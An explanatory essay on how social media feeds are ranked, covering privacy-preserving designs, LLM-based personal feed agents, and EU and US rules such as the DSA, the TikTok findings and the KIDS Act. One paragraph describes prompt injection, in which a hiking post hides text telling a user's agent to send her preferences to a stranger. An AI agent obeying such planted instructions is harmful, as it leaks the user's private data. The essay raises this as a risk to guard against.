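The simplest way to use less data is to score posts only on their content. The Jigsaw rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did this, so they needed no data about the reader. But they only reordered posts that Facebook, X and Reddit had already chosen using personal data. A feed built entirely from content scores would show everyone the same posts, unless people chose whom to follow or described what they wanted.

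Content scores can also become personal data. Grok gives posts on X political labels, which can be linked to whoever wrote them. Bekavac and Mayer consider labelling identifiable users' posts close to processing special-category data. They also think X's optional counts of the labelled posts each person sees would allow inferences about that person's interests. If X used those counts to target ads, it could breach the DSA's ban. A platform can avoid this by discarding each label after ranking and never storing it with a person's identity.

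### Keeping data on the phone, or not for long

Anna's phone could keep her history and use it to rank several hundred posts sent by the platform. This suits goals that concern only Anna, such as matching her interests, but not bridging or fairness between groups, which depend on comparing people.

The platform would also need some information from phones to improve its models. Each phone could protect its user by adding random noise before it reports anything. Suppose 30 per cent of users like a video. Each phone tosses a virtual coin, then reports the truth on heads and a random yes or no on tails. The platform would find that 40 per cent of the answers were yes. It could subtract the 25 points due to chance and double the remainder to recover the true 30 per cent.

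But if Anna's phone reports yes, there is only a 56 per cent chance that she liked the video. This protects her privacy but makes the report much less useful for choosing her next video. *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) discusses this trade-off between accuracy and privacy in differential privacy, a family of methods that limit what anyone can learn from one person's data.

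A company could instead delete data quickly. Biega and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which matrix factorisation worked just as well with only the last one to seven days of someone's ratings, especially when few people limited their data. That would be enough for many film recommendations, but not for a goal that takes months to measure. If a platform deleted everything after a week, it could not tell whether a change to the feed had brought users like Anna back more often by the end of the year, unless it kept totals for whole test groups.

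Keeping data only briefly also protects people less than it seems to. If X deleted a person's old ratings but kept the user factor estimated from them, it would still hold an inference about that person's politics. Data from a single session can be revealing too. Check My Ads argues that platforms should need consent to personalise ads even from the current session, because AI systems can use a few signals to exploit people's vulnerabilities.

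### Asking people to donate data

People could also volunteer their data to researchers or to a platform. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge depended on such volunteers, but fewer than 7 per cent of the people its researchers contacted installed the extension that recorded their feeds. People willing to share their feeds, moods or ethnicity may differ from everyone else, and those with the most to fear from disclosure are probably the least likely to volunteer. Donated data can still show whether a feed harms a group or treats it unfairly, as long as enough members take part. But a platform can't use them to personalise the feeds of people who didn't donate.

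### A personal agent that filters the feed

*Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing platforms' recommenders with an AI agent that works for the user. A user might tell the agent that she wants news from her friends, hiking ideas and respectful political arguments. The agent would keep a written description of these preferences, which she could read and correct, and a record of what it had already shown her. It would search blogs, Bluesky, Threads, LinkedIn and Mastodon, compare what it found with the description, and put the results in one feed.

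A conventional recommender learns what a video is about partly from who watches it, so it needs data on many people's behaviour. A language model can analyse the video and Anna's request directly. An earlier essay, *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024), calls agents that do this "Attention Guardians" and says they would not need behavioural data to function.

Lazar and colleagues say that regulators could forbid the collection of such data without making rankings worse. They cite research in which written preference profiles performed about as well as matrix factorisation, though large platforms now use much stronger models. They also acknowledge that only building and testing complete systems can settle the matter. With a history of only ten videos, the language models that Ghasemian and colleagues tested matched people's interests better than YouTube did. But the models were reordering YouTube's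 own suggestions, so the result doesn't show that they could replace its recommender.

Designers often give agents behavioural data anyway. *iAgent* (2025), which describes an agent meant to shield users from recommender systems, notes that recommendation agents commonly use people's past interactions as memory. That saves Anna from explaining every preference, but the agent then uses the history it was supposed to make unnecessary.

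The agent might also know more about her than any single platform does. To combine her feeds, it would need access to her accounts on each service, and it could learn who her friends are on all of them. In her written preferences, she might state what a platform can only guess, such as her religion or the illness she would rather not read about. Lazar and colleagues accept that more accurate descriptions of users would make users' control over those descriptions more important.

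They also warn about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in ordinary content. For example, a post about hiking could contain text telling Anna's agent to send her preferences to a stranger. They think that no current language-model system is immune, but that the dangers are not clearly worse than those of today's feeds.

Whether a company gets Anna's combined profile therefore depends largely on where the agent runs. In 2025, Lazar and colleagues thought it plausible that personal devices could run that year's most capable models within two years. If Anna's own phone ran the agent and stored its memory, she could use data from every service without giving the combined profile to a company. The agent would still have to request posts from those services, and each service would see the requests it received. If Meta or Google ran the agent on its own servers,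 she would be giving that company the combined record that EU law forbids it to assemble without her consent, and she would probably have to consent before the agent could work.

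## What do laws require of the goals a feed pursues?

Article 5(2) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits the data a company may use to rank a user's feed. Laws that deal with the ranking itself mostly work by requiring a platform to disclose its main ranking criteria, offer a feed without profiling, assess and reduce the risks its feed creates, or follow stricter rules for minors.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets the duties on disclosure, profiling and risk. Its heaviest obligations apply to "very large" platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The strictest rules for minors come from American states and from EU proposals that are not yet law.

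### Disclosing the criteria

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except those run by small companies, to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. They must name the most significant criteria and give reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several rankings, it must let users switch between them from the part of the app where they see the feed.

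A company can do all this without publishing any weights. Suppose the platform ranking posts A and B from the first example truthfully discloses that a like counts for more than a reply. Post A ranks first if a like has 1.1 times the weight of a reply, but post B ranks first if it has 1.5 times the weight. Anna can't tell from the disclosure which of these feeds she has.

Article 27 also lets the platform choose its own criteria. An owner who wanted the feed to boost his own posts could comply with this article by disclosing the boost, although other parts of the DSA might still restrict this.

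### A feed without profiling

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. This version doesn't have to be a chronological feed. TikTok's version shows videos that are popular in the user's area and around the world. It still ranks by engagement, but it uses everyone's behaviour instead of the individual user's.

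Facebook and Instagram offered feeds without profiling too, but the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom complained that they were hard to find and that the apps kept switching people back. On 2 October 2025, less than four weeks before a national election, the Amsterdam District Court largely agreed. It held that a choice that doesn't last defeats the purpose of the law, and that Meta's design was a dark pattern, an interface that steers people away from what they would otherwise choose. The court gave Meta two weeks to let Dutch users directly choose a feed without profiling and keep it, or pay a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

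Meta said it would appeal, and argued that the European Commission, rather than national courts, should enforce the DSA. The case matters beyond the Netherlands because a small campaign group obtained an order within weeks, while the Commission's investigations take years. But the order covered only how people reach the alternative feed and whether it stays on, so Meta could keep the same objective for everyone who didn't switch.

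The EDPB takes a similar view of these choices in its guidelines on the DSA and the GDPR, which it finalised on 17 September 2026. It says platforms should present the options equally, avoid nudging people towards the profiled one, and respect their choice. While the unprofiled option is on, a platform should also stop collecting and processing data to profile that user. Otherwise, a company could show Anna an unprofiled feed while still updating her profile in case she switches back.

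### A duty to reduce risks

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. Platforms must consider how their recommender systems contribute to each risk. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks, which can include changing the algorithm.

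In engineering terms, this is a constraint. The company may still maximise engagement if it keeps the risks acceptably low, but the law doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or specify how much engagement the company must give up. The Commission and the courts must decide both case by case, and TikTok is the first big test.

### The TikTok findings of February 2026

On 6 February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and "highly personalised recommender system" could harm users (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission said that constant new videos can put people into "autopilot mode" and weaken their self-control, much as moreishness does in Kleinberg's model. It also said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as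 how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it.

The Commission considered TikTok's existing screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and its parental controls too demanding of parents' time and skill. It wanted TikTok to phase out features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system. TikTok rejected the findings as completely false, according to Particle.news' *EU Finds TikTok’s Addictive Design Likely Breaches Digital Services Act*.

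Most of these changes affect parts of the app other than the feed. For example, a screen-time break interrupts Anna after an hour but does not change the order of the videos.

### The "rabbit hole" findings of November 2026

On 6 November, the European Commission addressed the ranking itself. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which the more someone interacts with a kind of video, the more of it TikTok recommends. This can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission preliminarily found both TikTok's assessment of the risk and its measures against it inadequate.

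Officials told reporters that psychologists, psychiatrists and system-design specialists had helped investigators study some 20,000 videos. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that the investigators deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. One video about what someone eats in a day may do no harm, but officials argued that hundreds in a row can.

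The Commission also said that TikTok's methods for varying the feed didn't work, that refreshing it helped only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes its explanation that the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of people's "choice to see less of certain content".

A value model can easily produce this result. Suppose a feed adds 0.05 points for each second Anna is likely to watch, and subtracts 1 point from videos like those she has marked "not interested". It predicts that she will watch a diet video for 60 seconds and a cooking video for 30.

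| Video | Points for viewing time | Points for her request | Score | Score without viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diet | 3.0 | −1 | 2.0 | −1 |
| Cooking | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

The diet video stays on top even though Anna has asked to see fewer videos like it. If the company removes viewing time from the ranking, her request determines the order.

The Commission suggested that TikTok disable viewing time as a signal, rely more on users' explicit preferences, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. The algorithm could still use other measures of engagement, such as likes and comments. Relying on explicit preferences could also harm some users, because someone with an eating disorder may sincerely ask for more videos about losing weight.

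TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gave users direct control over what they see. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret to stop platforms from preparing for them. TikTok, however, may inspect the investigation file.

TikTok may hold the best evidence on whether changing a feed can prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal review, according to which TikTok had withheld changes meant to do this from a control group of about 10 per cent of its users. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022. Comparing the group with other users should show how well the changes worked.

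Neither set of findings is final. TikTok can reply in writing, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators before deciding. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover. The February case was still at the preliminary stage in November, nine months later. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) counts five preliminary findings against the company, with no far-reaching consequences so far. One of the five, on advertising transparency, ended in binding commitments.

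Isola (2026) notes in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the TikTok case has implications for every very large platform with a similar feed. The European Commission (2026) told the European Parliament that it also has open proceedings against Facebook and Instagram over the effects of their algorithms on minors.

### New York and California

American states have restricted personalised feeds for children more directly. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, which the governor signed in June 2024, prohibits platforms from giving anyone under 18 an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. California passed a similar law, SB 976, three months later.

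Both laws define an addictive feed as one that selects or orders other users' posts using information about the user or their device, with exceptions such as posts from accounts the user has asked to see. Despite the name, the definition doesn't depend on the feed's effects on children or its objective. A feed would therefore count as addictive if it used a teenager's survey answers to find videos she would consider worth her time, but not if it showed every teenager the posts with the most angry replies.

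The New York law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. She published draft rules in September 2025. California's law already applies to users whom a platform knows to be minors, and its duty to check users' ages is due to start on 1 January 2027.

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged the California law as a violation of free speech. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let the limits on feeds stand. It reasoned that some personalised feeds may express a platform's views and others may not, so a court couldn't strike down the rule for all of them. The court blocked only one of the provisions before it, a requirement that platforms hide like counts from minors by default. Google, Meta and TikTok brought their own cases in November 2025, which let courts examine each company's feed separately.

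Australia's government set out a different limit in a September 2026 plan for feeds restricted to the accounts people follow. Unless such a rule also fixes the order of posts, a platform could rank them by predicted replies, and people who follow many accounts would still see the most provocative posts first. The rule would change TikTok far more than Facebook, because people mostly watch TikTok videos from accounts they don't follow.

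### The EU's proposals

The DSA's general rule on minors, Article 28, requires platforms to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. The Commission's non-binding guidelines on the rule, published in July 2025, recommend that minors' feedback should have a "lasting impact" on their feeds, as the Knight-Georgetown Institute notes. The European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs* reports that Parliament called for a ban on engagement-based recommendations for minors in November 2025.

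The Commission proposed binding rules on 17 September 2026 in the EU KIDS Act. Most news coverage was about its minimum age of 15 for opening a social media account without a parent. Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, describes what Article 10 would require of recommender systems for anyone under 18:

- They must give "priority and primary weight" to preferences that the user has stated.
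- They must switch off, by default, recommendations driven by implicit engagement signals, such as how long a minor watches a video.
- They must not use personal data from outside the service.
- They must not suggest content that puts minors at risk, including when the risk comes from seeing it repeatedly.

Companies would also have to evaluate these systems on quality, safety and mental health. Officials said the TikTok investigation had directly inspired the provision on engagement signals.

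"Primary weight" is hard to enforce as written, because a rare signal, such as copied links on X, can have little influence even with a large weight. If few teenagers state any preferences, a platform could give those preferences the highest weight in the formula and still rank most feeds by other signals. The default ban on implicit signals restricts platforms more, though the words "by default" suggest that a teenager could turn those signals back on.

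The rules could also reach many adults. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, explains that they would apply unless the platform had established that a user was over 18. Anna might therefore get the minors' feed until she proved her age, which would mean giving up some privacy. The EDPB advises platforms to avoid age checks that identify people unambiguously, and not to rely on the DSA's rule on minors alone to justify storing a user's age permanently.

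The Commission's proposal for a Digital Fairness Act followed on 11 November 2026. It would turn an existing directive on unfair commercial practices into a regulation and add nearly twenty new obligations, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that these would include an off switch for addictive features. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The Parliament and the national governments still have to agree on both proposals before either becomes law, and they could change the clauses on ranking.

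### What a chronological feed changes

Many supporters of these laws expect a feed without personalised ranking to be better for people or for politics. The largest test of that idea ran on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess and a team of academics and Meta researchers published the results in *Science* in 2023.

Researchers recruited 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users. From late September to late December 2020, Meta gave a random group on each platform a chronological feed and left the others with the usual algorithm. The researchers tracked what people saw and did, and surveyed them about politics.

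People with the chronological feed spent less time on both platforms, and some of the time they saved went to competitors. The Instagram group, for example, spent more time on TikTok and YouTube on their phones. A rule that covered only one company would therefore move some people from one engagement feed to another.

What people saw also changed, in both good and bad ways:

- Political posts became more common on both platforms.
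- Posts from untrustworthy sources became more common on both, by about two-thirds on Facebook.
- Uncivil posts became much rarer on Facebook.
- Facebook users saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

The increase in untrustworthy sources is a warning to legislators, because a platform's ranking includes its penalties for misinformation and spam, and a law that removes the whole ranking removes those too. However, Facebook took emergency measures around the election, and Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues calculated in 2024 that these had cut misinformation in the ranked feed by about a quarter. The increase would probably have been smaller if the chronological feed had been compared with Facebook's algorithm without those measures.

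Despite these changes, the researchers found no significant effect on affective polarisation, disagreement about issues or political knowledge. By the rule of thumb used earlier, even two equal groups of about 11,000 each can reliably detect only effects above roughly 0.04 standard deviations. The experiment could therefore have missed an effect as small as the 0.027 found in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

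The experiment also could not show what would happen if everyone switched to a chronological feed. The participants' friends still had the algorithm, publishers still wrote for it, and, as on X, the participants still followed accounts it had shown them. A chronological feed might have more effect on a 15-year-old opening her first account, because no algorithm would have influenced whom she follows. But the experiment measured adults' politics, whereas laws for minors are mostly about sleep, compulsive use and mental health, so its null result on polarisation is little evidence of whether those laws would work.

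### Objections about speech and cost

Platforms argue that choosing and ordering posts is speech, like choosing a newspaper's front page, and that limits on feeds also restrict what people can find. The US Supreme Court partly accepted the comparison in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), for feeds that apply a platform's own content standards. It did not decide whether the comparison holds for algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online".

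If courts build on that distinction, a company that ranks purely by predicted clicks might have a weaker free-speech claim than one that favours civil or accurate posts. States could then regulate engagement feeds more easily than feeds with a social purpose. That would help legislators who want less engagement ranking. But any American government would struggle to require a particular alternative, because telling a company which values to promote looks much more like dictating its speech than limiting engagement ranking does.

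Supporters of the California law reply that it removes no posts and that teenagers can still search for anything and follow anyone. The Commission makes a similar point about TikTok, and Dreyer observes in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that the KIDS Act regulates almost exclusively the design of services, not their content. This argument is strong for a ban on using viewing time, because the ban applies equally to comedy and diet videos. It is weaker for the ban on harmful repetition, because a platform can't limit repeated videos about sadness without deciding which videos are about sadness.

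The losses a law causes depend mainly on which feed it makes the default. If 5 per cent of Facebook's users chose a chronological feed and each spent 20 per cent less time there, as in the experiment, total use would fall by only 1 per cent. If every user had that feed by default and kept it, the fall could approach 20 per cent, and advertising income would probably drop too. Small creators would also lose a way to reach people who don't yet follow them. Supporters can answer that people may wish they hadn't spent some of the lost time on the feed, but this is easier to defend for children's use in the middle of the night than for adults' use in general.

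### Does any of these laws set a goal?

No law in force in the EU, New York or California prescribes what a feed should maximise. Platforms can meet disclosure rules without changing the objective. The requirement to offer an option without profiling and the state laws restrict the data a feed may use, but a platform can comply with them by showing everyone whatever gets the most engagement overall. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA can rule out an objective, or part of one, if it causes too much harm. The Commission's request that TikTok stop using viewing time is the clearest attempt to do this so far, but it isn't yet a decision.

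Article 10 of the KIDS Act would come closest to setting a goal, because it would put a minor's stated preferences first. It would still leave the minor to supply those preferences, whereas China's rules specify the values a feed must promote. European legislators have good reason not to specify values, but as a result the company still chooses the goal when a minor states no preference.
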